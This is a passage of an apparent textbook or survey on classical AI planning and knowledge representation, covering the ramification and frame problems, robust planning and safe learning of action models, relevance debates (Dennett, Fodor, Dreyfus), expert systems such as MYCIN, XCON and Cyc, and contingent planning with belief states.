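The constraint doesn't determine where the cup is after the push. The box is in R1, so the cup must be in R1 if it is still on the box, but the constraint also holds if the cup falls off and stays in R2. A reasoner that looks for the smallest change consistent with the constraint finds two candidates, one in which the cup changes rooms and one in which it stops being on the box. Neither set of changes contains the other, so the reasoner can't choose between them, as in the Yale shooting problem.

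Fangzhen Lin's 1995 suitcase example shows the source of the trouble more clearly. The suitcase has two latches and springs open when both are up. It starts closed, with the first latch up and the second down, and somebody flips the second latch up. The constraint "if both latches are up, the suitcase is open" allows the suitcase to open, but it also allows the first latch to drop while the suitcase stays closed. The constraint is logically equivalent to "if the suitcase is closed and one latch is up, the other is down", and neither version states that raising both latches causes the suitcase to open or that a closed suitcase doesn't cause a latch to drop.

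Lin added that direction with a predicate for causation. In his version, two raised latches *cause* the suitcase to be open, and a fact can change only if something causes it to. No rule causes a latch to drop, so the suitcase opens. In 1997 Michael Thielscher proposed causal relationships of the form "this change causes that change, under this condition". The reasoner starts with the action's direct effects and applies the relationships one at a time until the state satisfies every constraint. The direct effects of the push put the robot and the box in R1, but the state still has the cup in the old room, even though it is on the box. The relationship "when a thing changes rooms, whatever is on it does too" then moves the cup. If a spoon lay on the cup, applying the relationship again would move the spoon.

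Causal rules keep operators short because one rule about support covers every object and every action that moves things. But whoever writes the rules has to know the causes. If a hard push tips the cup onto the floor of R2, the rule predicts the wrong room for the cup.

### Planning with a model known to be incomplete

Modelers often know which parts of a model are uncertain even when they cannot resolve the uncertainty. In 2007 Subbarao Kambhampati called planning with such partial models "model-lite planning" and argued that many applications will never have complete models. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011) formalized the idea in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* by adding lists of possible preconditions, additions and deletions to each operator's usual lists. The modeler weights each possible entry by the estimated probability that it is real, or by ½ if there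 is no estimate.

Each uncertain entry is either part of the true model or not, so K entries define 2^K complete candidate models. The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the candidates in which it works:

> R(π) = sum of Pr(Dᵢ) over all candidate models Dᵢ in which π reaches the goal

If the entries are independent, a candidate's probability is the product of one factor per entry. The factor is the entry's weight w if the candidate includes the entry and 1 − w if it does not.

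Take the box plan again. The lock on D1 is on, but the latch is worn, and the modeler puts the chance that it stops the robot at 0.3. (The lock does not work from the R2 side, so it matters only on the way in.) The box is heavy, and the modeler puts the chance that the robot can push only light boxes at 0.2. These two possible preconditions give four candidate models:

| Lock stops the robot | Weight stops the push | Probability | Box reaches R1 |
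|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | No |
| Yes | No | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | No |
| Yes | Yes | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | No |

The plan's robustness is 0.56. Adding a possible effect with weight 0.9, that the cup moves with the box, brings the number of candidates to eight but leaves the robustness at 0.56 because the goal doesn't involve the cup. If the goal also requires the cup to stay in R2, the plan works in only one of the eight, and its robustness falls to 0.56 × 0.1 = 0.056.

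If the robot has a reliable action for unlocking doors, putting it first raises the robustness for the original goal to 0.8. Trying GOTHRU repeatedly would not help, because the latch will hold every time or not at all. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar example of a gripper that may be unable to lift heavy balls. Its attempts will either all fail or all succeed. A second attempt has a fresh chance of working when the outcome depends on chance in the world, but here the uncertainty comes from ignorance about the model.

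The robustness measure also depends on what happens when an action fails. Under the STRIPS rule, an action whose precondition is unmet has no defined result, so the whole plan fails. Nguyen and colleagues instead assume that a failed action leaves the state unchanged and the plan continues, which lets them add backup actions. In their example, with two actions and three uncertain entries, the plan has a robustness of ¾ when all weights are equal and 0.55 when one possible precondition has a weight of 0.9. Under the STRIPS rule, the same plan would score ½ and 0.1. The higher figures are appropriate for a robot that stops gently at a locked door, but not for one that damages its arm trying to open it.

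To find robust plans, they represented each uncertain entry as a hidden fact that never changes and gave the result to an existing probabilistic planner. In one test domain, robots load heavy containers onto trucks, and for each manufacturer there is a 0.7 chance that none of its robots can do this. A plan that uses robots from k manufacturers therefore has a 1 − 0.7^k chance of success. With five manufacturers available, the planner took 246 seconds to find a 48-action plan with a robustness of at least 0.3, and 551 seconds to find a 66-action plan for 0.4. The longer plan used robots from all five manufacturers, although fewer would have been enough. With two manufacturers, no plan could reach 0.6. When the researchers added uncertain entries to standard domains at random, the planner found fewer chances to improve its plans and had difficulty reaching the required robustness in the time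 allowed.

*Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) uses the robustness measure to guide the search itself. In most of the domains tested, its planner, PISA, found better plans in less time than an earlier planner for incomplete models.

None of this covers gaps the modeler has not noticed. If nobody has flagged the lock as a possible precondition, the box plan's robustness is 0.8, and if nobody has flagged anything, it is 1. The weights are also personal estimates, though using records of past runs can reduce reliance on them. An extension of PISA draws on successful plans. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) describes a method that generates weighted candidate models from an incomplete model and example runs, then looks for the plan most likely to succeed across those models.

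### Learning operators from observed runs

Other researchers use records of past runs to learn the operators themselves. The usual input is a set of triples (s, a, s′), each giving the state before an action, the action and the state after it. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, start from what successful runs prove about an action a:

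```
preconditions of a:  at most the facts true before a in every run
effects of a:        at least the facts that became true after a in some run,
                     at most the facts true after a in every run
```

A fact cannot be a precondition of an action if it was false before even one successful run of that action. Any fact that changed during a run must be an effect, because in a classical domain nothing else could have changed it. When several models of the action fit the data, Stern and Juba always choose the most cautious one, which has as many preconditions and as few effects as the data allow.

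Suppose that the log contains two successful passages from R1 to R2 through D1:

| True before the action | Run 1 | Run 2 | Learned precondition after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's room | R1 | R1 | R1 |
| Door D1 | Unlocked | Unlocked | Unlocked |
| Light in R1 | On | Off | None |
| Box's room | R2 | R3 | None |

After run 1 alone, the learned operator would allow the robot through D1 only when the light is on and the box is in R2. Run 2 removes those two conditions. The requirement that the door be unlocked remains after any number of runs, because a robot can't get through a locked door. The learned operator therefore avoids the failure from the start of this section without anyone having to think of the lock. But the log had to record whether the door was locked. If it recorded only rooms and boxes, the learned GOTHRU would have the same gap as the handwritten one.

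Stern and Juba call a learned model safe if every action it permits is possible in reality and leads to exactly the predicted state. They prove that the cautious model is safe. Its preconditions include all the real ones, so any action it permits can be carried out. The model can lack a real effect only if the fact that the effect makes true was already true before the action in every run. That fact is then a learned precondition, so it is true before the action and stays true afterward. A classical planner can therefore use the learned model, and every plan it finds will also work in the real domain.

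In exchange, the method gives up completeness. The planner may find no plan where one exists, and with no recorded runs it has no actions at all. Nor can the agent experiment to learn more, since an experiment might fail. Stern and Juba have in mind settings such as medical nanorobots, where replanning after a failure would be impossible. They do limit how often the planner will come up short. Let |A| be the number of actions, |X| the number of state variables and d the largest number of values a variable can take. It is enough to observe

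> m ≥ (2 ln d · |A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

runs to have a probability of at least 1 − δ that the planner will fail on no more than a fraction ε of solvable problems. The new problems must come from the same distribution as the observed ones. The three-room example has two variables with three values each (the rooms of the robot and the box) and eight specific actions, because the robot can go through either door in either direction, with or without the box. For ε = δ = 5 percent, the bound is about 3,600 runs.

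The number is high partly because the method learns about each door and direction separately. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) presents a method that learns operators with parameters, such as GOTHRU(door, from, to), so a run through D1 also provides evidence about D2. Its bound does not grow with the number of objects, and is 324 runs for a small delivery domain with the same 5 percent limits.

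In practice the method needed far fewer. Juba and colleagues tested it on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, and it recovered the real operators from one run in eleven domains and from two runs in the other. They compared it with FAMA, a learner that looks for any model consistent with the data. On the largest problem in a floor-painting domain, their method needed 16 triples and FAMA needed 52. They stopped each test when the learned model matched the real one, which they already had. Someone learning an unknown domain can't tell when the two match, although the learned model is safe at every stage.

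FAMA can also return an unsafe model, because consistency with successful runs is a weak test. Juba and colleagues point out that a model with the right effects and no preconditions is consistent with every successful run. A GOTHRU without a lock condition would pass the test for the same reason.

### Learning side effects

The cup is harder to learn than the lock. Suppose the log contains one push with the cup on the box, after which the cup is in R1, and one push with the cup on the floor, after which it is still in R2. The first push implies that "the cup is in R1" is an effect of PUSHTHRU, but the second rules that out. No STRIPS operator fits both runs, because the effect is conditional on the cup being on the box.

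*Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) proves that learning a useful safe model of conditional effects can require exponentially many samples. The task becomes manageable if the number of facts in a condition is limited in advance. The paper's algorithm, Conditional-SAM, keeps every condition that the data have not ruled out. If the cup was on the box and the box was heavy in every run where the cup moved, either fact may explain the movement. The learned model then permits a push only if both conditions hold, neither holds, or the cup is already in R1, because the outcome is certain in those cases.

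These safety proofs assume a complete log without errors, but a real robot's camera will sometimes misread a scene. Learners that eliminate every hypothesis the data contradict can then lose the correct one after a single bad observation. Juba and colleagues expect their method could handle some kinds of random noise, though safety would then be highly probable rather than guaranteed. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability*, a 2026 paper, addresses incomplete observations. It tests two learners with parts of their observations masked, including the parts that the action affects, and describes its own learner, NeSyAM, as robust to the missing information.

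Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, address noise and side effects together. In their example, a robot wipes a plate and knocks off a soda can that the wiping action does not mention. Their method, OHCAM, looks for relationships that connect the affected object to the objects in the action, such as "the can is on the plate". It gives each hypothesis a score:

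> score = α^(number of conditions) × ε^(number of wrong predictions), with α and ε between 0 and 1

Suppose the robot makes ten pushes, four of them with the cup on the box, and let α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. "The cup never moves" is wrong four times and scores 0.0001. "The cup always moves" is wrong six times and scores 0.000001. "The cup moves if it is on the box" has one condition and no errors, and scores 0.5. A misread image would multiply that score by 0.1 without eliminating the hypothesis. OHCAM also chooses its own experiments, favoring actions for which the leading hypotheses predict different outcomes.

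Jewett and colleagues allowed each method 100 actions of experience in six simulated domains, then ran the resulting plans without feedback and counted a task as solved only if no action failed:

| Domain | OHCAM | Conditional-SAM | OLAM (STRIPS effects only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 96% | 100% | 20% |
| Maintenance | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Briefcase | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Miconic | 100% | 82% | 0% |
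| CityCar | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| Nurikabe | 96% | 0% | 0% |

Conditional-SAM had advantages here, including demonstrations from a planner that used the true model. But it did badly in the larger domains because 100 actions were too few to rule out enough conditions, which left its operators too restrictive. OLAM solved tasks only in Satellite, the one domain without conditional effects.

The researchers also tested OHCAM on a robot arm with about 5 percent noise in perception and execution. After 250 practice actions in each of two tabletop settings, it solved all ten tasks with magnetic blocks that stick together and all five plate-cleaning tasks. A model without conditional effects solved 20 percent of the block tasks and 40 percent of the plate-cleaning tasks. Fifteen tasks is a small sample. OHCAM also returns the most probable model it has found and does not guarantee that the model is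 safe. Because it learns by trying actions whose results are uncertain, the robot may have to knock over some cans before it can predict when they will fall.

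## Relevance, common sense and the limits of rule-based systems

Suppose the box-fetching robot has correct operators that cover both the lock and the cup. Its database also holds everything a good caretaker knows about the building, such as who has which key, when the cleaners come and which lights flicker. Almost none of this matters to fetching BOX1, but a few facts may. If the cleaners wax the floor of R2 on Fridays and today is Friday, the push may go wrong. The robot has to find such facts in time, without working through all the others.

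The relevance problem is how an agent finds what matters to a decision without considering everything. Philosophers often call this the frame problem too, but solutions to the technical frame problem, such as successor state axioms, don't help the agent decide which of a million well-written statements to look at first.

### Three robots and a bomb

The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduces the problem in *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about three robots. Each robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a locked room, where a time bomb will soon go off. The first robot finds the key, works out that pulling the wagon out will bring the battery with it, and does so before the bomb goes off. But the bomb is on the wagon too, and it explodes outside the room, destroying the robot.

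The robot had the fact it needed, because its database recorded that the bomb was on the wagon. Dennett traces the failure to the STRIPS assumption. The action's description didn't mention the bomb, so the robot's model still had the bomb in the room. This is the same fault as in the example of the cup on the box, and the same kind of causal rule would fix it.

The designers therefore build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the color of the walls. The bomb goes off as the robot is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. A program that assumes persistence could have skipped the proof about the walls. But pulling the wagon does turn its wheels, and it also stirs the air, wears the floor and moves the wagon's shadow. A reasoner that derives every effect never finishes, however compact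 its axioms are.

The third robot tags implications as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb explodes. The tagging saves no time because the robot has to derive an implication before it can tag it. Even a quick check of each stored fact would be too slow, since checking a million facts at a thousand per second takes almost 17 minutes. Adding axioms about relevance does not help either. Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, who explains that axioms in a logical system only permit more conclusions. The system would still produce all the unwanted theorems, plus new ones about their irrelevance.

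Dennett also argues that this differs from the philosophical problem of induction, which asks how experience justifies beliefs about the future. He imagines giving the second robot perfect knowledge of probabilities, including the probability that the wheels will make a noise (0.7864), that no live elephants are in the room (0.999996) and that the bomb will stay on the wagon (0.997). The robot still has to pick out the last of these before the bomb explodes. The argument succeeds because a robot can have a true belief and still fail to retrieve it in time.

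### Sleeping dogs

Some AI researchers objected that the philosophers were discussing a different problem. Patrick Hayes, who named the frame problem with McCarthy, wrote that the philosopher Jerry Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers the philosophers' objections only superficially related to the original problem. Hayes is right about the name, and Dennett apologizes to him and McCarthy for borrowing it. But the wider problem remains. As Lormand acknowledges, anyone who wants to explain human thinking as computation has to meet the philosophers' challenges somehow. An engineer who only wants a useful program doesn't have to, and can avoid much of the problem by keeping the program's task narrow.

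Drew McDermott, who co-created the Yale shooting problem, used the term "sleeping dog" strategy for what most symbolic programs do in practice. The program updates the parts of its database that describe what an action changed and leaves the rest unchanged. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard updates the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard without examining the other entries. The amount of computation depends on the number of listed changes and hardly at all on the size of the database.

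The strategy updates a large database quickly, and STRIPS is an early instance of it. But it misses side effects, such as the movement of a spoon in the cup. Critics ask how the robot could determine that it had revised everything the action affected. Fodor called the problem of when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem". McDermott replied that people also miss consequences they know enough to derive, as beginners at chess do.

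McDermott's reply shows that the demand for certainty is unreasonable, since no person could meet it either. Dennett suggests that people avoid trouble partly by remembering useful lore and checking their progress often, rather than by planning especially well. Neither point explains why the things people overlook are so often harmless.

Fodor also attacked the assumption behind the strategy, that most things stay the same when an agent acts. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is on. When he switches the refrigerator off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so one small action changes a huge number of facts. This is easy to handle in logic, since one axiom can cover all the particles. Fodor's point is that "most things don't change" is true only for a suitable choice of properties, and someone has to make that choice.

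Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, explain why nobody uses the concept of a fridgeon. Nothing further follows from inferring that a particle is a fridgeon, whereas learning that some food is refrigerated lets you infer that it will keep longer. This is a good reason to leave fridgeons out of a model, but it doesn't provide a procedure for choosing what to put in. Fodor's example is therefore a minor problem for a planner whose vocabulary people have already fixed, but a bigger one for the hope of building a general agent that works out its own vocabulary.

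### Must a rational agent consult everything?

Fodor's main argument compares everyday belief with science, where evidence for a theory can come from anywhere. He holds that any belief may likewise bear on any other, given suitable background beliefs. The day of the week seems irrelevant to a box, for example, until the robot takes the cleaners' schedule into account. No boundary fixed in advance can therefore separate the relevant beliefs from the rest. Computation, however, works on the form of the particular symbols a program is processing. Relevance depends on how a belief relates to the whole body of beliefs, so a computer could guarantee a correct judgment only by consulting all of them, which would take far too long. Because people make such judgments quickly, Fodor concludes that a computational theory of mind faces a fundamental barrier in explaining how they settle what to believe.

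The argument does not show that an agent must examine everything that may be relevant. An index can make every item available without making anyone read them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a web search for "banana" and "mandolin", which finds the pages containing both words, among billions, in a fraction of a second. A process can therefore be open to any information and still be fast. But a user gives the search engine the two words, and Fodor's question is how a mind comes to look up bananas and mandolins together in the first place.

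Sperber and Wilson reject the premise that people consult all the relevant evidence they have. Their example is choosing a dinner for Granny. You decide on osso bucco, a veal dish, because she likes Italian food and praises a restaurant that specializes in it. Her remark that good veal is no longer available is also in your memory, but you don't think of it. The decision is reasonable, although you missed something relevant. If rationality required considering all the available evidence, it would be hard to say why you needn't also consult libraries and other people's memories.

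This is a version of bounded rationality, the view that a rational agent must account for its limited time and computing power. Sperber and Wilson define information as more relevant the more it changes your beliefs and the less effort it takes to process. If you hold a ticket in a lottery with prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000, learning that you have won $500 is more relevant than learning that you have won one of the three prizes, because you can infer more from it. It is also more relevant than a convoluted statement from which you can deduce that you won $500 only by checking whether 49 is the square root of 2207, because that statement would change your beliefs in the same way but take more effort to process.

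They propose that the mind follows the path of least effort, starting with what is easiest to notice and remember. It continues a line of thought while the effects are growing and drops it when they shrink. Competition from other thoughts roughly determines when it stops. They accept that it will sometimes stop too early.

Fodor replied to such proposals that somebody still has to explain which facts a heuristic should consider. Suppose the robot considers only facts that mention the robot, the box or the door. It quickly finds the cup on the box, but it misses the waxed floor. If the rule also covers facts about the rooms, the robot finds the wax, along with the color of the walls and the number of chairs. The computation each rule requires is easy to measure, but the rule's usefulness depends on what tends to matter in this building.

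This answer refutes the claim that a heuristic explains good judgment merely by limiting search, but it doesn't rule out a computational process that learns a good boundary. Sperber and Wilson partly explain how such a boundary could arise. They suggest that evolution and learning have made the things people notice easily, such as sudden noises and faces, more likely than average to matter. They add that memory keeps together information that is often useful together. But most of the explanation would have to come from a theory of memory, and they say they don't have one of their own.

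### The regress of contexts

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticized AI since the 1960s, thought that symbolic programs could not draw the boundary between relevant and irrelevant facts at all, because relevance depends on context. When the robot takes a cup from the cupboard, it matters that the cup can now be filled if the task is to make tea, but that the shelf is now clear if the task is to clean the cupboard. A rule-based program must therefore identify its context from features of the situation. Which features are relevant depends on a broader context, which the program must also identify. Dreyfus concluded that the programmer faces a regress.

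*The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (Gryz, 2013) illustrates this with a picture in which one must already have recognized a face to see two dots as eyes. Gryz adds that in the bomb story, the outside temperature becomes relevant if it is cold enough to freeze the bomb. He considers it hopeless to specify in advance which statements are relevant in which contexts.

The regress does not prove that a system cannot recognize contexts, because it assumes that a system can do so *only* by first interpreting each context in a broader one. A system could respond directly to a few cues, at the risk of an occasional mistake, or interpret the dots and the face together, with each interpretation supporting the other. The regress also stops if a person supplies the outermost context, as Shakey's designers did when they built a laboratory containing only rooms, doors and boxes.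 But the program then has the limitation that the argument describes well: it works within the context its designers chose and has no means of detecting when it has left it.

Minsky and Roger Schank, another AI researcher, tried to store ready-made contexts. Their "frames" and "scripts" described stereotyped situations and specified what a program should pay attention to and assume. Dennett thought such programs behaved sensibly while the world matched their stereotypes, but that when it did not, they could not recover gracefully and carried on like insects following a fixed routine. He described the approach as solving the agent's frame problems in advance. The designer has to anticipate the situations and add any unforeseen ones when they arise.

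### Does the problem survive outside symbolic systems?

Dreyfus attributed the difficulty to a wrong theory of mind. He thought people respond skillfully to what a situation calls for, without first storing facts and then selecting among them. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) describes this diagnosis but defines the problem more broadly, as the difficulty of explaining how any "non-magical" system can be sensitive to relevance that changes with context. Even a system with no written facts would need this sensitivity. Dreyfus complained that Rodney Brooks's robots, which had no central model, avoided the problem by responding only to fixed features of their surroundings.

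Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars suggested in 2005 that the brain spreads the work of judging relevance across many specialist processes. These run in parallel, and each monitors a shared "global workspace" for information relevant to it and contributes its own response. No central process has to search all the information, as one would in Fodor's account. The proposal still needs an explanation of how the specialists acquire good standards of relevance and how the workspace chooses among competing contributions.

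Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, argues that the frame problem affects computational systems in general, including deep neural networks. One example is the rule that someone invited to dinner by a colleague should bring a gift. The invitation may be an email or a remark in a corridor, and the gift may be wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child. The same words are not an invitation if the colleague is asking how to invite someone else. According to Miracchi, no formal rule connecting inputs with outputs captures this, because whether something is an invitation or a gift depends on its relation to people and circumstances. Computation responds only to the form of its inputs, so it can imitate such understanding only under tightly controlled conditions.

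The premise about form is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow. A process that responds to form can reliably track a relation in the world if evolution, training or design has tuned it to the right forms. How widely it can do so is a question for experiment. The paper's evidence that deep networks transferred poorly to new problems predates today's language models, which recognize invitations in many wordings. Miracchi doesn't rule out artificial agents with this ability, and proposes studying how computation, a body and an environment can together produce sensitivity to relevance, beginning with simple robots. The problem therefore remains after the move away from stored sentences, but as a question about what makes a system's sensitivity reliable and how far it extends.

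### MYCIN and the patient with cholera

Expert systems tested the symbolic approach on practical work. An expert system is a program that holds a specialist's knowledge of one field, usually as a large collection of if-then rules. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s, advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and meningitis. One of its rules ran roughly as follows:

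```
if   the organism's stain is gram-positive
and  the organism is spherical
and  it grows in chains
then it is a streptococcus (certainty 0.7)
```

MYCIN reasoned backwards, much as STRIPS did. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that would name one, then checked their conditions using other rules or laboratory results, and asked the physician about any it could not settle. If every condition of a rule held, MYCIN added the conclusion to its database with the rule's certainty. If that certainty was 0.7, a second rule supporting the same conclusion with certainty 0.4 would raise the total to 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82. MYCIN then used further rules to recommend antibiotics, and could show the physician the rules behind its advice.

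McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reports that MYCIN, used as intended, scored better than medical students, interns and practicing physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial diseases who worked under the same restrictions. He adds that if a user enters that a patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before the two weeks were over, because nobody had treated the diarrhea.

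The advice follows from sound knowledge about bacteria and drugs, but nothing in the program connects killing the bacteria with keeping the patient alive. McCarthy lists the kinds of things that MYCIN's variables could stand for: bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. The list does not include illness, death or patients. MYCIN asks for a patient's name, age and sex, but it has no variable for patients because no rule compares one patient with another. Before anyone could correct the tetracycline rule by adding a condition, they would have to extend the vocabulary so that a rule could mention a patient who dies before the treatment works.

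McCarthy calls such systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers intended and usually don't detect their own limits. MYCIN did detect one kind of limit, replying "unrecognized response" when a user entered the name of a bacterium missing from its database. The cholera case is more dangerous because MYCIN recognizes every word the user enters, even though the situation is outside its scope.

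We can't tell from a hypothetical case like this how often MYCIN would have given bad advice in a hospital. McCarthy expects a physician would know to treat the diarrhea, and thinks the program does reasonably well if its user has common sense and understands its limits. MYCIN never went into routine use, and the experts he asked disagreed about whether it could. Some thought it would be suitable if someone kept its database up to date. For example, the database had no entry for the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, which researchers understood only after MYCIN was finished. Others thought it was nowhere near usable except for experiments, because it couldn't recognize its own limitations.

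### The upkeep of XCON

XCON did go into routine use. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used it from 1980 to check customers' orders and work out how the parts of each computer should fit together. But it was hard to maintain. Elliot Soloway, Judith Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 60 rule changes a week.

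These changes were needed because the company kept introducing new products, which made correct rules out of date, and not because the system lacked common sense. Each change was also harder than the rule's length suggested, because the rules worked on a shared description of the order and a new rule could affect which others applied. The 1987 paper describes XCON's performance as satisfactory but its upkeep as increasingly difficult, and the company was rebuilding it with a method that gave the rules more structure. XCON is evidence that a rule-based system can be useful and still become steadily harder to keep correct.

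### Cyc and the cost of common sense

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984, at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in Texas, to try to fix the brittleness of AI programs by giving them the common sense they lacked. Gryz explains the need for it with two sentences from Terry Winograd's work on language. In the first, the police refuse the students a permit because "they feared violence", and in the second because "they advocated revolution". The grammar is the same, but a reader knows that "they" means the police in the first sentence and the students in the second. A program needs some knowledge of police and students to work this out.

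Lenat's team planned to enter around 100 million such pieces of knowledge by hand. According to Gryz, up to 30 people at a time went through newspaper articles, advertisements and encyclopedia entries, writing down what a reader must already know to understand them, such as that water flows downhill and that nobody can walk through a closed door. After six years they had entered just over a million assertions, a pace at which the full set would have taken about 600 years.

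Lenat continued the work at a separate company, Cycorp. In a 2025 retrospective, the writer Yuxi Liu estimates that over four decades the project used about 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million to produce about 30 million assertions, and finds no evidence that Cyc achieved general intelligence. That judgment is fair based on the public record, but Cycorp published little that outsiders could test, so we can't tell whether Cyc had too few facts, the wrong facts or too weak a method for using them.

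There is some reason to doubt the method. Gryz remarks that a database of facts is useless without a mechanism for applying them to real problems, and a larger database makes them harder to apply. Cyc's designers divided their assertions into "microtheories", groups that share assumptions, so that a query could run within one part of the database. This is the kind of heuristic boundary Fodor discussed. It reduces the search, but only if someone or something has already chosen the right microtheory for the question.

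### Why symbolic AI declined

These cases involve several difficulties that need different remedies:

| Difficulty | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The program lacks a fact or a concept | MYCIN has no concept of death | More knowledge and a wider vocabulary |
| The program has the fact but doesn't find it in time | Dennett's second and third robots | A better organized memory |
| Too many combinations of steps to try | Planning with many objects and actions | Better search methods and faster computers |
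| People must write and revise the knowledge | XCON's 3,100 changed rules a year | Better tools, or learning from data |

A remedy for one problem can make another worse. Every fact that staff added to Cyc filled a gap in its knowledge but also gave the program more to search and the staff more to maintain.

People in the field have disagreed about which difficulty mattered most. In his 1973 report to the British Science Research Council, James Lighthill stressed the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as problems get larger. McCarthy thought the key problem was expressing common sense formally, and that far too few scientists were working on it. Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, argued in 1987 that intelligent behavior depends mainly on having a great deal of knowledge, which was the reasoning behind Cyc. Dreyfus thought the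 whole approach was mistaken and that neither more facts nor faster search would have made it work.

Gryz treats search and common sense as separate obstacles and considers common sense the harder one. His example of search is finding the shortest route through 50 cities, which he says no computer could do in our lifetime. That is true only of a program that tries every order, of which there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴. George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson found the shortest tour of 49 American cities in 1954 by mathematically ruling out almost all the alternatives. Long searches were a serious obstacle for early programs, but researchers could shorten them for many problems without giving the programs more knowledge.

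Gryz also doubts that researchers ever solved the technical frame problem. If they had, he asks, where are the thinking machines that the problem supposedly prevented? He suspects that researchers lost faith in logic and moved on. But the absence of such machines is weak evidence that the problem is unsolved, because a program with perfect axioms for persistence could still fail for any of the reasons in the table.

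## Planning ahead for what the agent does not know

Designers often know that a robot will start without certain facts, or that some of its actions can have more than one outcome. They can describe this uncertainty to the planner, which then searches for a plan that works in every possibility they listed. This approach drops two classical assumptions, full observability and determinism.

### A box in one of two rooms

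Suppose the robot is in R1 and BOX1 is in either R2 or R3. Each case has its own plan:

```
Box in R2:  GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2)
            PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1)

Box in R3:  GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2)
            GOTHRU(D2, R2, R3)
            PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D2, R3, R2)
            PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1)
```

Under the STRIPS rule, no single sequence of actions works in both cases. The box has to move, so the sequence must include a push, and the box stays in its original room until the first one. That push has to start from either R2 or R3, and its precondition is false if the box is in the other room. A classical planner accepts only one initial state, so somebody would have to guess where the box is, and the plan would be guaranteed to work only if the guess was right.

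A planner can avoid the guess by working with a belief state, the set of world states that the agent considers possible. If we write each state as the robot's room followed by the box's room, the initial belief state is {(R1, R2), (R1, R3)}. The planner may use an action only if its precondition holds in every state in the set. It then applies the action to each of them:

> b′ = {γ(s, a) : s ∈ b}

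Going through D1 produces {(R2, R2), (R2, R3)}. The robot's room has changed, but the box's room is as uncertain as before.

To reduce the uncertainty, the robot needs a sensing action. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) defines a contingent planning problem by its facts, physical actions, sensing actions, a formula describing the possible initial states, and a goal. Each sensing action has a precondition and a set of facts whose truth it reveals without changing the world. The box-fetching robot could have this one:

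```
LOOK(box, room)
  precondition:  INROOM(ROBOT, room)
  reveals:       whether INROOM(box, room) is true
```

When the robot looks in R2, the belief state splits into {(R2, R2)} and {(R2, R3)}. Each part contains a single state, so ordinary classical planning can finish the job. The result is a contingent plan, which branches on what the agent observes:

```
GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2)
LOOK(BOX1, R2)
if INROOM(BOX1, R2):
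    PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1)
otherwise:
    GOTHRU(D2, R2, R3)
    PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D2, R3, R2)
    PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1)
```

The robot never looks in R3. If the box isn't in R2, R3 is the only remaining possibility in the belief state.

### Knowing which action to take

In each possible state some sequence of actions would fetch the box, yet the robot can't fetch it without finding out which state it is in. *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (Moore, 1980) studies this difference between having a suitable action available and knowing which action that is, using the example of a safe. Anyone with normal abilities can physically dial the combination that opens the safe, but someone who doesn't know the combination can't open the safe that way. Planning systems typically treated an agent as able to achieve a goal if it was physically able to perform an action that would achieve it,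 even if it didn't know which action that was.

One remedy is to make "the agent knows the combination" a precondition of dialing it. Moore considers this too specific because it doesn't connect the safe with similar cases, such as needing to know someone's phone number to call them or where a place is to push a block there. His general principle is that an agent must know what action it is going to perform. If it knows how to dial combinations in general, it knows what a particular act of dialing is once it knows which combination and which safe. Similarly, "push BOX1 out of the room it is in" describes a useful action wherever the box is, but the robot can't carry it out without knowing which room that is.

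Moore defines an agent as knowing a statement if the statement is true in every possible world compatible with what the agent knows. The same definition works for belief states. At the start the robot knows the box isn't in R1, because that is true in both possible states, but it doesn't know that the box is in R2.

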